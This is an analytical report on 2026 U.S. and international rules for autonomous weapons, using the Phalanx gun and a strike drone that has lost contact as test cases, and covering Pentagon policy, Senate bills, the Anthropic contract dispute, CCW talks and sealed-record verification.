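American policy limits automatic fire but does not require a person to approve each attack. Directive 3000.09 requires the Department of Defense to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service, this judgment can be about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and does not require a human in the loop. A captain who has considered those questions can therefore switch a Phalanx to automatic mode and still comply.

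### What "appropriate" judgment requires

The Arms Control Association points out in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) that nobody has clearly defined "appropriate". Leaving the word undefined lets one rule cover a homing missile, a ship's gun and a radio jammer, which need different amounts of operator attention, but it also means the word will rarely stop an official who wants to approve a weapon.

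The requirements that accompany the phrase are more specific. Testers must show that a weapon works as expected against an enemy trying to defeat it. The weapon must complete its engagements within the time and area its commander and operator intended. If it can't, it must stop or get further input from the operator. Its displays must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the machine performs. The armed services must certify that operators have the right training.

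Some of these duties address the failures of 2003, nine years before the directive's first edition. In Hawley's account, the officer who ordered the Patriot launchers to "ready" did not know, or had forgotten, that the batteries were in automatic mode. A display that showed the mode clearly might have prevented the launch that followed. But the policy sets no minimum time for an operator to think, so a gun can comply even if its supervisor has only two seconds to stop it.

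The Defense Department's main directive on autonomy does not apply to mines. It requires no human judgment over a moored naval mine, even though nobody chooses which ship the mine will sink. Other rules govern mines, but the exclusion makes it hard to read the directive as a general principle that people must decide when to use lethal force.

### Which weapons skip the senior review

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before it enters service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before service. A weapon needs this review even if only one of its modes is autonomous. It needs another if its algorithms, missions,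 surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures become substantially different from those the officials approved.

The directive exempts four kinds of weapon from the review:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel targets for local defence, "to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks" on bases with people in them or on crewed vehicles and ships;
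- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that engage materiel targets to defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels on operations;
- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against materiel targets.

The exemption for bases and crewed platforms closely fits the Phalanx. It covers time-critical attacks, which leave too little time to decide, and saturation attacks, which involve too many weapons at once. These are the two reasons for having an automatic mode. Because an aircraft is a materiel target, the exemption can also cover automatic fire at a piloted jet. It includes networked defence, in which the gun is not at the base it protects.

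The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is looser. It does not require the defence to be local or the attack to be time-critical, and there is nobody aboard to save. A gun on a robot boat could fire automatically at a crewed patrol boat that came too close and still qualify, provided that an operator supervised it. The 2012 edition exempted only the defence of "manned" installations and platforms. The department added uncrewed vehicles in 2023 for a practical reason, since a robot boat that cannot defend itself is easy to destroy. But the boat's supervisor may be far away and depend on a radio link that the enemy can jam. The directive classes a weapon as operator-supervised if its designers gave operators the ability to intervene, so a weapon could qualify even though its supervisor might lose contact with it in battle.

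Exempt weapons still have to meet the judgment standard and pass testing and legal review. Officials must document why a weapon is exempt before development and again before fielding. A commander may not use or modify the weapon outside its exemption without the senior officials' approval. Setting a base's counter-drone gun to fire at passing trucks, for example, would need that approval. This rule addresses the worry that automatic defence will gradually become automatic attack, though it depends on the department policing itself.

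The directive treats a strike drone that has lost contact differently depending on what the drone does next. If a pilot has already locked it on to a target and it has no autonomous mode, it is semi-autonomous and exempt. If it searches for its own target, it is autonomous, and no exemption covers it because it is attacking and nobody can stop it. The department can still field it if the officials approve it both times, and the deputy secretary can waive the review for urgent military need. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable provisions of the defence act for the 2026 fiscal year.

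American policy therefore distinguishes the ship's gun from the searching drone, contrary to what premise 3 implies. It makes the drone harder to approve, but both weapons can enter service.

### The memoranda of 2026

The department can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress. Since late 2023 the law has required the secretary to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days and explain why, according to the Congressional Research Service. A later law requires an annual report, through 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, but neither law lets Congress block a change.

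In January 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth issued a memo on military AI strategy that promoted faster use of AI and told officials to write "any lawful use" terms into contracts for it. Human Rights Watch says the memo apparently dropped the requirement for human judgment. A strategy memo does not cancel a directive by leaving out one of its rules, and on 21 April the Congressional Research Service still described the judgment standard as a current requirement. Human Rights Watch may still be right about the practical effect, since people who run weapons programmes pay attention to what the secretary emphasises in his latest memo.

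President Trump's memorandum of June 2026 gave the department 90 days to update the directive. That order would make little sense if the January memo had already replaced it. The 90 days ran out in September, and it is not clear whether the department has issued a new edition. The 2023 revision extended an exemption meant for crewed ships and bases to robots. Another revision could exempt interceptors that hunt for drones far from any base, or could remove the senior review altogether.

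### Four proposals in Congress

Members of Congress introduced several bills in June 2026 that would put limits into law. On 2 June, Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, which would ban autonomous weapons with listed exceptions. On 4 June, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which would require human supervision "to the maximum extent practicable" but contains no ban. On 8 June, Senator Adam Schiff of California introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, which would turn much of the directive into law and add stricter rules for drones.

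The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote the proposal with the best prospects into its annual defence bill, which it approved by 18 votes to 9 on 10 June (Congressional Research Service, *FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). The Arms Control Association reports that the Republican majority accepted the text on autonomous weapons, which largely follows a bill from two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The committee also adopted substantial parts of Kelly's bill, including the phrase "ultimate human responsibility" (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, 2026).

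The Senate Armed Services Committee says in its summary that the text puts the department's review process into law. The text also prohibits applying lethal force "without incorporation of appropriate levels of human judgment", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026). This is less strict than the headline suggests, because a weapon that the directive allows already meets that standard. The committee also urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. The firmest prohibition is on using AI or autonomy to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

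None of the four proposals would require a sailor to approve each shot from a Phalanx. Gillibrand, who would ban most autonomous weapons, included an exception for defending ships. This is good evidence for premise 2's prediction that states, or at least the United States, will not give up automatic defence. It also suggests that few people who write such laws intend the strictest version of the requirement.

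### How the bills protect the ship's gun

Gillibrand's exception repeats the directive's wording on crewed platforms, but her bill also defines the terms. Local defence means defending a "specifically defined geographic defensive area" or a high-value physical asset for "a specifically defined period of operation approved for the system concerned". A materiel target is a weapon, munition, military vehicle, vessel, aircraft, unmanned system or other military object, but never an individual.

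A Phalanx that defends a destroyer against missiles for a set period meets all of these conditions. A crew that left the gun in automatic mode indefinitely would break the time limit. But the bill sets no maximum, so an official could approve the gun for ten minutes, a six-month deployment or longer. The time limit would do little to help a captain foresee what the gun might encounter unless officials chose short periods.

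The definition of a materiel target also does not settle how to treat pilots. It excludes people but includes military aircraft, so the exception covers automatic fire at a crewed jet if the attack is time-critical or part of a saturation attack. A ship's crew usually has minutes to decide whether to fire at a jet, so a strict official could refuse to call such an attack time-critical. An airliner falls outside the definition because it is not a military object, but the gun cannot distinguish it from a military aircraft.

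Gillibrand's bill leaves out the directive's exemption for weapons that protect robots. Under the bill, a destroyer could fire automatically at an incoming missile, but a robot boat could do so only if it was helping to defend a crewed ship. The reason could be that saving sailors justifies more risk than saving equipment. Oddly, though, the bill would ban a robot boat from firing automatically at a missile even if nobody on either side was at risk, while letting a crewed ship fire automatically at a piloted aircraft.

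The bill makes a separate exception for the "interception of surface-to-air missiles", which need not be supervised or limited to local defence. Read literally, this covers aircraft that shoot down missiles fired at them. The drafters may instead have meant interception by surface-to-air missiles, such as those fired by the Patriot system, which would be a far larger exception.

The secretary of defense would also have to certify that every excepted weapon had passed legal review and realistic testing, that its operators could stop it, and that officials had approved it only within limits of time, place and surroundings. The certification rule applies to the use of weapons as well as their purchase, and the bill provides no transition period for guns already at sea. The rule also covers semi-autonomous weapons, so the secretary would have to certify ordinary homing missiles. A navy could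 do that paperwork, but it would be a large task, and few people dispute the role humans play in using those missiles.

Schiff's exception is closer to the moral reasons for treating missile defence differently. Most of the bill's requirements would not apply to a system that sailors use "exclusively" against incoming munitions, rockets, artillery, mortars and missiles, provided that there is too little time for a person to authorise each engagement and that death or serious injury is not reasonably foreseeable. Testing requirements would still apply.

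Whether a Phalanx meets these conditions depends on how and where it is used. Against six missiles at once, the gun qualifies if no aircraft are near. Against one subsonic missile, it may not qualify, because a trained sailor has time to press a key. Near a busy airport, it fails because it could foreseeably kill an aircraft's crew and passengers. If the captain also uses automatic mode against jets, the gun fails the "exclusively" condition.

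A gun that falls outside this exception can still operate automatically under Schiff's bill. It is exempt from senior review on the same terms as under the directive, but it has to meet the bill's design rules, which limit its targets, area and time. It loses that exemption if its engagement zone includes "densely populated areas or essential civilian infrastructure". Officials would then have to certify that it could tell military targets from civilians in cluttered surroundings. This requirement would apply to a counter-drone gun defending a base in a city, where the speed argument for automatic fire is often as strong as at sea but the danger to bystanders is greater.

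The populated-area rule applies to weapons that defend bases and crewed platforms but not to weapons that defend robots. If a crewed vehicle and a similar robotic one drove through the same town with identical defensive guns, only the crewed vehicle's gun would need the extra review. Schiff's time-critical exception covers the listed defensive systems "or" unmanned aircraft systems. Read literally, this exempts certain drones, but the drafters probably meant systems that defend against drones.

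Kelly's bill protects the gun through one sentence, under which nothing in the bill would prohibit autonomous weapons "designed to intercept incoming threats where human supervision remains part of the operational design". This exception applies whether the threat is a missile or a jet, and it has no limit on place or time. Supervision only has to be part of the design, so the exception does not guarantee that anyone is watching the gun when it fires.

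The committee's text would require weapons to let people supervise them and intervene, have a fail-safe way to restore manual control, and record how they select targets. A Phalanx already has a manual mode and an override. If the committee's version of the review carries over the directive's exemptions, little would change for the gun except the record-keeping.

### The strike drone that has lost contact

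The proposals disagree much more about a drone that keeps searching when its link fails. Gillibrand's proposal would ban it, though the secretary could request an exception. The secretary would have to explain why semi-autonomous weapons or a human in the loop could not do the job, and describe safeguards against "flash wars", conflicts that machines escalate faster than people can react. Congress would then have to pass a joint resolution naming the weapon and its mission, and the permission would expire after three years.

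This procedure answers the objection that a ban would leave the United States defenceless against a new threat, and it makes elected legislators responsible for the choice. Its weakness is that it can be slow. The bill limits how long a committee can hold up the resolution, but the resolution still needs majorities in both houses and normally the president's signature. Supporters would reply that countries decide on and build attack weapons over years, so delay matters less than it would in responding to a missile already in the air.

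Under Schiff's bill, an armed drone that loses communications may not choose and attack a target on its own, whether a single object, a particular group or a whole class or type, unless an authorised operator has already selected that target. The drone could therefore continue towards a truck it had already locked on to, but could not search for any truck to attack.

A lawyer could still argue that if the operator selected "enemy tanks" as a class before launch and then lost contact, the drone would only be attacking a class that a person had already selected. That reading would allow almost every drone that searches for targets. Under the better reading, the particular tank is an individual target that nobody selected, so the drone may not attack it. The 2012 edition of the directive contained a similar rule for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, but it mentioned only individual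 targets and specific groups. Schiff presumably meant his longer list to make the rule stricter, but the shorter version would have been clearer.

Kelly's bill would require a fail-safe way to take manual control when an enemy jams or deceives the weapon. But jamming makes manual control impossible, and the duty applies only "when appropriate given system design". A manufacturer could design a drone to work without a link and argue that supervision was therefore not appropriate. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation would still have to certify, before the military fielded such a drone, that it allowed "ultimate human responsibility". The bill defines this as the ability to "supervise, intervene in, or terminate" the use of force, again when appropriate to the design. That qualifier would leave the director room to refuse certification or to approve almost anything.

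The table applies each text to the gun and the drone. "Review" means the approval of senior officials.

| Text | Ship's gun, automatic, against a missile | Ship's gun, automatic, against a crewed jet | Drone locked on before losing contact | Drone searching after losing contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive of 2023 | Allowed without review | Allowed without review if time-critical or a saturation attack | Allowed without review if it has no autonomous mode | Allowed after review |
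| Senate committee's bill | Allowed | Probably allowed | Allowed | Probably allowed after review |
| Gillibrand's bill | Allowed if certified | Allowed if certified and time-critical or a saturation attack | Allowed if certified | Banned unless Congress approves |
| Schiff's bill | Allowed, with few duties when time is short | Allowed under design rules | Allowed under design rules | Banned on the better reading |
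| Kelly's bill | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if the test director certifies it |

Gillibrand's and Schiff's bills show that legislators can loosen the requirement enough to allow the Phalanx without also allowing the searching drone, so Premise 3 is wrong if it means that no rule can do both. Premise 3 fits Kelly's bill better, because "when appropriate given system design" can be read to cover nearly any weapon. All five texts also allow automatic fire at a crewed jet in at least some circumstances, which is the hardest use of the gun to justify.

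### What the supervisor would need

A rule that accepts supervision instead of approval works only if the supervisor has a chance to intervene. Gillibrand's bill is the most demanding on this point. It would require an accountable decision-maker, or a chain of them, to have training in how the weapon can fail, access to the reasons for its outputs, and the "authority and practical ability" to stop it. The word "practical" could rule out a stop button that nobody has time to press. But these requirements apply only "as appropriate to the application", so an official could decide that a practical veto was not appropriate for a gun that has only seconds to fire.

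Schiff's bill would make a "designated commander" accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, with "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control". It defines the commander as the highest-ranking officer in the chain of command with authority over the weapon. For a ship's gun, that could be an admiral hundreds of miles away instead of the captain who can see the radar picture. The right test for a supervisor is whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. The bill suggests this test but does not require it.

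Kelly's training rules address the Patriot crews' problems more directly. Operators would need regular assessments in identifying targets by hand, because that skill can fade when they rely on automation. They could also report doubts about a weapon without fear of reprisal.

The most useful part of Kelly's bill may be its incident repository. Officials would have to record every case in which a weapon selected the wrong target, "regardless of whether engagement was ultimately executed". Those records would show how often operators correctly stop a weapon, which accident investigations cannot. Supervision would look valuable if operators had stopped 38 of 40 recorded wrong selections, but nearly useless if they had stopped two. The committee's text includes a repository that would also record near misses.

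The committee's bill would require the director of operational test and evaluation to check that autonomous weapons work as expected in realistic conditions. This added work would require money, but the Arms Control Association notes that the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funds by two-thirds.

### What reached the final defence bill

The House committee's draft addressed targeting software and would have the Pentagon write guidelines for AI that can "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. The guidelines would cover programs like Maven, which the Phalanx exemptions do not concern. The House rejected the terms for debating its defence bill in July but had passed a version by mid-October, when Cooper and Burke (2026) compared it with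 the Senate committee's text in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*. That month the Center for American Progress, in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI*, urged negotiators to include strong limits in the final bill.

The 8 December text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) keeps a section on standards for "networked, autonomous, kinetic" protection against small drones, so the proposal for automatic guns on Army vehicles has survived in some form. Another section sets requirements for the autonomy of unmanned surface vessels. It is unclear whether the Senate committee's provisions on human judgment also survived. If they did not, the directive remains the main American rule on the human role in these weapons, and the department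 can change it without asking Congress.

### The Anthropic dispute

A supplier can also try to set a limit by contract. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. It later asked the companies to allow the use of their models for "all lawful purposes", according to the Congressional Research Service. Anthropic was reportedly willing to adapt its terms but refused to allow use for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons.

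Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense" but that today's frontier AI systems were not reliable enough to power them. The company's objection is closer to Cummings' demand for proof of performance than to the view that a machine must never decide to kill, and it could stop applying once models improve. It also has little bearing on the Phalanx, which relies on a few fixed tests and does not need a language model.

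American law does not generally require a person to approve an attack. The directive is the department's own policy, and it permits autonomous weapons after review. "All lawful purposes" could therefore include using a fully autonomous drone that complied with the laws of war, and Anthropic's refusal would have added a limit that was not in the law.

The Pentagon reasonably argues that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide which lawful weapons to use. A commander would also want assurance that software will stay available during a war even if its maker objects to a mission. But a company can ordinarily decline to sell a product for a use it considers unsafe, and the government can buy elsewhere. The government went further on 27 February 2026, when President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth then directed the Pentagon to designate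 the company a supply-chain risk and bar defence contractors from working with it.

Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts on 9 March. A federal district court in California granted a preliminary injunction on 26 March. On 8 April the appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to suspend the measures. The Congressional Research Service described that refusal as undoing the injunction. As of 21 April, the courts had ruled only on what should happen while the cases continued, not on whether the government may punish a supplier for holding to such a limit.

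OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's collapsed. According to OpenAI's published account, the agreement allows all lawful purposes but bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The clause is much weaker than it first appears, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgment, not human control. OpenAI has said that the agreement holds the Pentagon to the rules in force when it was signed, which would guard against a looser directive later, but the 2023 edition of the directive already allows autonomous weapons.

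OpenAI's technical limit may matter more. The company said that its models would run only in cloud data centres, not on the weapons themselves. A drone that loses its radio link cannot reach those models, so they cannot choose its targets from then on. The models could still choose a target before launch or direct drones while their links work.

A contract ban on "fully autonomous weapons" also works poorly when a drone loses contact with its pilot. Suppose a supplier's software runs on a drone that the pilot can stop at any time. If the enemy jammed the link and the drone went on to search and attack, it would have become fully autonomous, and the Pentagon would be in breach of contract. A clearer term would require the drone to stop selecting targets when it loses contact, as Schiff's bill does.

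Even with a clear term, a supplier would struggle to verify that a person had approved an attack. A request to rank 40 vehicles by military importance would look the same whether an officer studied the answer or another program sent the top-ranked vehicle's position straight to a drone. On a classified network, the supplier might not see the request at all. Anthropic reportedly had to ask the Pentagon how it was using Anthropic's AI model, Claude. Other reports said Claude had played a part in the January 2026 operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

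The Pentagon could give suppliers a record of each approval, including the officer's identity and the time. This would help detect unapproved attacks, but an officer can press the approval key without looking at the target, and a program can be set up to press it. Gillibrand's bill would require AI contractors to report security failures and unauthorised actions by their models to the Pentagon, the most serious within 72 hours. None of the bills would require the Pentagon to tell a contractor whether a person had approved an attack.

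## What a treaty could allow and how it could be checked

A treaty that banned every weapon able to select and engage targets by itself would cover the Phalanx. The proposals with the most support avoid this by banning some autonomous weapons and limiting how armed forces may use the rest.

### The Red Cross position and the two-tier approach

In May 2021 the ICRC asked states to prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and those that apply force against people. It would allow other autonomous weapons to attack only military objectives by nature, for a restricted time and over a restricted area, in places without civilians. A person would have to supervise them and be able to switch them off.

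A Phalanx that defends a ship against missiles on the open sea for ten minutes, with a sailor watching, stays within all these limits. Nobody supervises moored naval mines, so the limits, read literally, would outlaw them, although most navies regard them as lawful. Drafters could leave mines to the treaties that already govern them, but that would be another exception for a weapon already in service.

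The ICRC's plan is a strict version of what diplomats call the two-tier approach, which bans one tier of weapons and regulates the other. UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended in 2023 that states conclude such a treaty by 2026. According to *Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a page from the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), the treaty would prohibit weapons that work "without human control or oversight" and that nobody can use lawfully.

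Many governments can support a two-tier treaty because each has its own view of what the first tier would ban. In 2022 France, Germany and five other European states proposed banning weapons that operate completely outside a human chain of command, which few armies would want. The ICRC would also ban a sentry gun that shoots people by itself, even if a commander had authorised it and an operator was watching. Neither proposal would ban the Phalanx.

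### What the expert group's text would mean for a ship's gun

Governments discuss these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with 128 parties that adds a separate protocol for each type of weapon. On 4 September 2026, its group of governmental experts adopted a report containing elements of a possible agreement. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes the report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026), from the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, reports that the definition excludes cases in which the people planning or carrying out the attack decide the specific target and timing.

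A Phalanx in automatic mode appears to fit this definition. It can kill a pilot, and nobody chooses the particular object it fires at or when it fires. In manual mode a sailor decides both, so the gun falls outside the definition. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), counted a weapon as autonomous even if an operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". Under that wording, a sailor who adjusts the gun's speed limits before switching it to automatic is using an autonomous weapon. The same draft allowed for "the possible exclusion of certain types of systems", which could let navies ask for an exemption later.

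A navy's lawyers might also argue that the text does not cover the Phalanx because the gun cannot tell a missile from a jet, and so detects targets without "identifying" them. In November 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), the experts provisionally agreed on wording that covered weapons that "identify and/or select" a target. A later draft mentioned only selecting and engaging, and Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* describes a dispute in September 2025 over whether to add "identify". The final wording requires all three functions: identifying, selecting and engaging. Still, the lawyers' argument is a poor reading of a text meant to protect civilians, because it would also exempt contact mines and would reward the use of crude sensors, which make a weapon most likely to hit the wrong thing.

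A weapon can meet the definition and still be legal. The December 2025 draft prohibits autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate or that nobody can use in compliance with the laws of war. It also prohibits using an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as the law requires. For other autonomous weapons, it calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control" and for states to limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements. According to 日本時事新聞, the final report keeps similar limits and calls for people to be able to stop or disable the weapon where feasible.

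A captain who clears the surrounding airspace and uses automatic mode for ten minutes would easily comply, while leaving the gun in automatic mode for a week near an airport would be hard to justify. But the draft sets no maximums, and most of these measures are worded as things states "should" do.

The December draft also makes a stop control optional. Under it, states should ensure that people can deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon destroys or disables itself. A searching drone that nobody can recall could therefore meet this provision with a timer that disables it. Such an agreement would not separate supervised weapons from fully autonomous ones, and its effect on the drone would depend on how tightly states set the other limits.

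By August 2026 the draft had lost an earlier restriction to military objectives by nature. The ICRC asked the experts to restore it and to ban autonomous weapons triggered by the "presence, proximity or contact" of a person, a phrase from the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 landmine treaty. The ICRC's clause would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents people. It would not cover a Phalanx firing at a jet, because the Phalanx's software detects a fast inbound object, not the pilot. The experts adopted neither proposal. The ICRC later said the experts had done little more than confirm general principles of existing law, according to 日本時事新聞.

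### What governments and campaigners want

The United States wants a text that is not legally binding. In a working paper of 4 November 2026, it argued that such a text is easier to revise as technology changes, and that states can apply it at once without waiting for ratification. It added that autonomy can reduce the danger to civilians and that nobody has shown a need for new legal limits. The argument about revision has some merit, since a treaty written in 2015 might have said little about drones that search for targets after losing contact. However, a text that governments can easily revise gives other countries little assurance about how those governments will act in a war.

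Russia maintains that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, so it sees no need for the new rule and needs no exception for defensive guns. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that Russia also raised procedural objections and cited an earlier paper in which it asked the experts to balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

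In 2022, China proposed a ban on what it called unacceptable autonomous weapons. It listed five features: the weapon is lethal, works without human intervention throughout its task, cannot be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations. If a weapon must have all five to count as unacceptable, the ban would cover almost nothing. A Phalanx would be acceptable because its crew can switch it off. So would a drone that searches for targets and has a stop control, even if an enemy could jam that control.

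On 29 October 2026 the General Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to urge the convention's parties to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and China abstained. Israel makes the Harpy and Trophy, so a strict treaty could hurt it more than most countries.

Seven countries led the push for a treaty: Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama. Other states moved towards their position over the preceding year. In September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 states that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the experts' draft, and a year later more than 70 were, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Stop Killer Robots (2026) noted that 66 of them belonged to the convention. During the November conference the campaign counted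 98 states that supported a binding agreement or were open to negotiating one. "Open to" is a broad category, and the campaign has an interest in a high count, but the vote in New York also suggests wide support.

Campaigners mostly do not ask navies to scrap their guns. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), from the Dutch peace organisation PAX, explains why PAX worries less about existing defensive systems than about newer weapons. The user is close by, understands the surroundings and can switch the system off. The targets are also simple and fixed, such as projectiles in the sky, so the operator can work out what might trigger an attack. These reasons cover a Phalanx shooting at missiles, but they are much less convincing for the same gun shooting at jets, or for a networked gun on an army vehicle whose supervisor is several kilometres away.

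These campaigners want to ban weapons that target people and to require meaningful human control over the others. They do not demand the rule that navies would refuse to follow, so Premise 2 is a weak criticism of them. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) called the experts' report incomplete but good enough to start negotiations.

### The Geneva decision of November 2026

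The convention's parties met in Geneva from 16 November to decide what to do with the experts' work. Most wanted a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty, but the convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. The talks on that mandate collapsed over Russian objections just before 5 a.m. on 21 November, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The parties instead told the experts to "elaborate by consensus" an instrument, and left its legal status open.

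| Proposal or decision | What the experts would write | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | A non-binding text | First version by the end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Seven states led by Austria, Brazil and others | A new protocol | Draft in 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Decision of 21 November | A text of undecided status | Report in 2028 | 10 days a year |

The experts will meet from 1 to 5 March and from 30 August to 3 September 2027. Their report in 2028 must recommend what legal form the text should take, including whether the parties should adopt it as a binding protocol. Since the experts also work by consensus, any government that opposed a treaty in 2026 can block that recommendation.

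Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but conceded that people could see the glass as half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate", and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The new mandate goes somewhat further than the previous one, from 2023, which required the experts to produce only elements that an agreement might contain. They now have to write the agreement itself. But the decision does not contain the word "negotiate", and two years of drafting could produce a non-binding text.

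### Why inspection is difficult

Even a binding treaty would have to address the second half of premise 4, that outsiders cannot check any difference between permitted and forbidden weapons. The December 2025 draft barely attempts this, since states would review their own weapons, investigate their own incidents, and share their review practices only if they chose to. The August draft did require weapons to be "traceable", meaning that people can reconstruct how they worked, but no known provision of either draft gives outsiders access to the evidence.

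Arms inspectors do best with large objects that they can count, such as missile silos. They could count Phalanx guns and confirm that each has the publicly known automatic mode, but they could not tell which mode a crew had used on a given day. On a newer weapon, the difference between modes may be one line in a settings file, which a crew could change before an inspection and change back afterwards. An inspector who read all the software might find a hidden automatic mode, but few navies would allow that, because an enemy could use the same software to learn how to defeat the gun. Even if the mode were removed, the next software update could restore it.

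Networks make it harder to decide what to inspect. Drafts before September 2026 described components as "functionally integrated" with a weapon. The final report describes them only as "operating together". EJIL: Talk! points out that in a network, the sensor that finds a target and the computer that validates it may change from one engagement to the next. A radar on one ship, a computer ashore and a gun on another ship might form an autonomous weapon for thirty seconds, and an inspector who visited the ship with the gun would find only part of that weapon.

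Some differences leave physical evidence. Ukrainian investigators reported that the Zaporizhzhia drones had no antennas and contained target-recognition code. Finding such code could help enforce a ban on weapons that search for people. Finding an antenna proves much less than finding none, because a drone can carry a working radio that nobody is using.

### Sealed engagement records

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists who campaign for limits on robotic weapons, proposed checking attacks instead of hardware. For each engagement, the armed forces would record what the operator saw and did, and who was accountable, and would keep the record themselves. A computer would run the record through a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short code. The same file always gives the same code,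 but changing one pixel of the video gives a completely different one. Nobody can reconstruct the video from the code or, in practice, make a second video that produces the same code.

The state would send the code to the treaty's organisation and keep the video secret. If another country later claimed that a drone had chosen its own target, the organisation would ask for the record of that attack, recompute the code and compare it with the one on file. If the codes matched, the state would not have altered the record since sending the code.

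The organisation would also want to know when the state made the record. A code that arrives at 21:15 proves that the record existed by then. The organisation could also publish a new random number every minute and require every record to include the latest one, so a record containing the 21:14 number could not have been finished before 21:14. A cheat would then have about a minute to fake a convincing video. But warships often keep radio silence to avoid detection, and if a captain sent the codes two days late, a forger would have that long to fake the record.

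Inspectors could also open records at random. If a share x of the sealed records shows a forbidden attack and inspectors open k of them, the chance of finding at least one is roughly

1 − (1 − x)ᵏ

If one record in every 100 shows a forbidden attack, opening 100 at random gives a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one, and opening 300 gives a 95 per cent chance. This assumes that the state sealed accurate records of its own violations. A government that meant to cheat would not do that, but one that wanted to know whether its units were ignoring the rules could learn a good deal from such samples.

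A seal protects a false record as well as a true one. If an officer approved an attack without looking at the target, the sealed record would still make it look as if a person had judged the target. A state could also carry out an attack and send no code at all. The organisation would notice only if somebody reported the attack and traced it to that state, and tracing is difficult when both sides fly similar drones. Even if nobody opens the records, a sudden increase in codes shows that an operation has begun. A state could hide this by sending a dummy code every minute, but the organisation would then learn nothing from the number of codes.

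The proposal works better than one might expect for a strike drone that loses contact, because the control station's record survives even though the drone's own memory usually burns. That record can show that a pilot marked a particular truck before the link failed. The operator of a drone that searches for its own targets has no such record. The two drones may have identical hardware, so an investigator could tell them apart only after an attack.

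A Phalanx in automatic mode fires without a person approving each engagement, so the log could instead record who switched the mode on, what the radar displayed at the time, and when somebody switched it off. If the state has not tampered with the recorder, these sealed records could be used to check a limit on time in automatic mode, such as ten minutes. They are much less suited to checking a requirement for human control, because no instrument can measure whether a sailor exercised judgment.

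Persuading governments to accept the system may be harder than building it. A country at war would have to show video from its own weapons to an organisation whose members might include the enemy. Most would probably refuse until the war was over, when the records would help to assign responsibility but would come too late to stop the attacks.

### What the landmine and blinding-laser treaties show

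The 1997 landmine treaty distinguishes between weapons by whether a person decides to fire them. It bans a Claymore, a mine that sprays steel balls in one direction, if a tripwire sets it off, but allows it if a soldier has to fire it by hand. Armies that joined could therefore keep their Claymores without the tripwires, although any soldier could fit a new one in minutes. About 160 countries have accepted the treaty, even though it depends on this distinction and has no regular inspections to check it.

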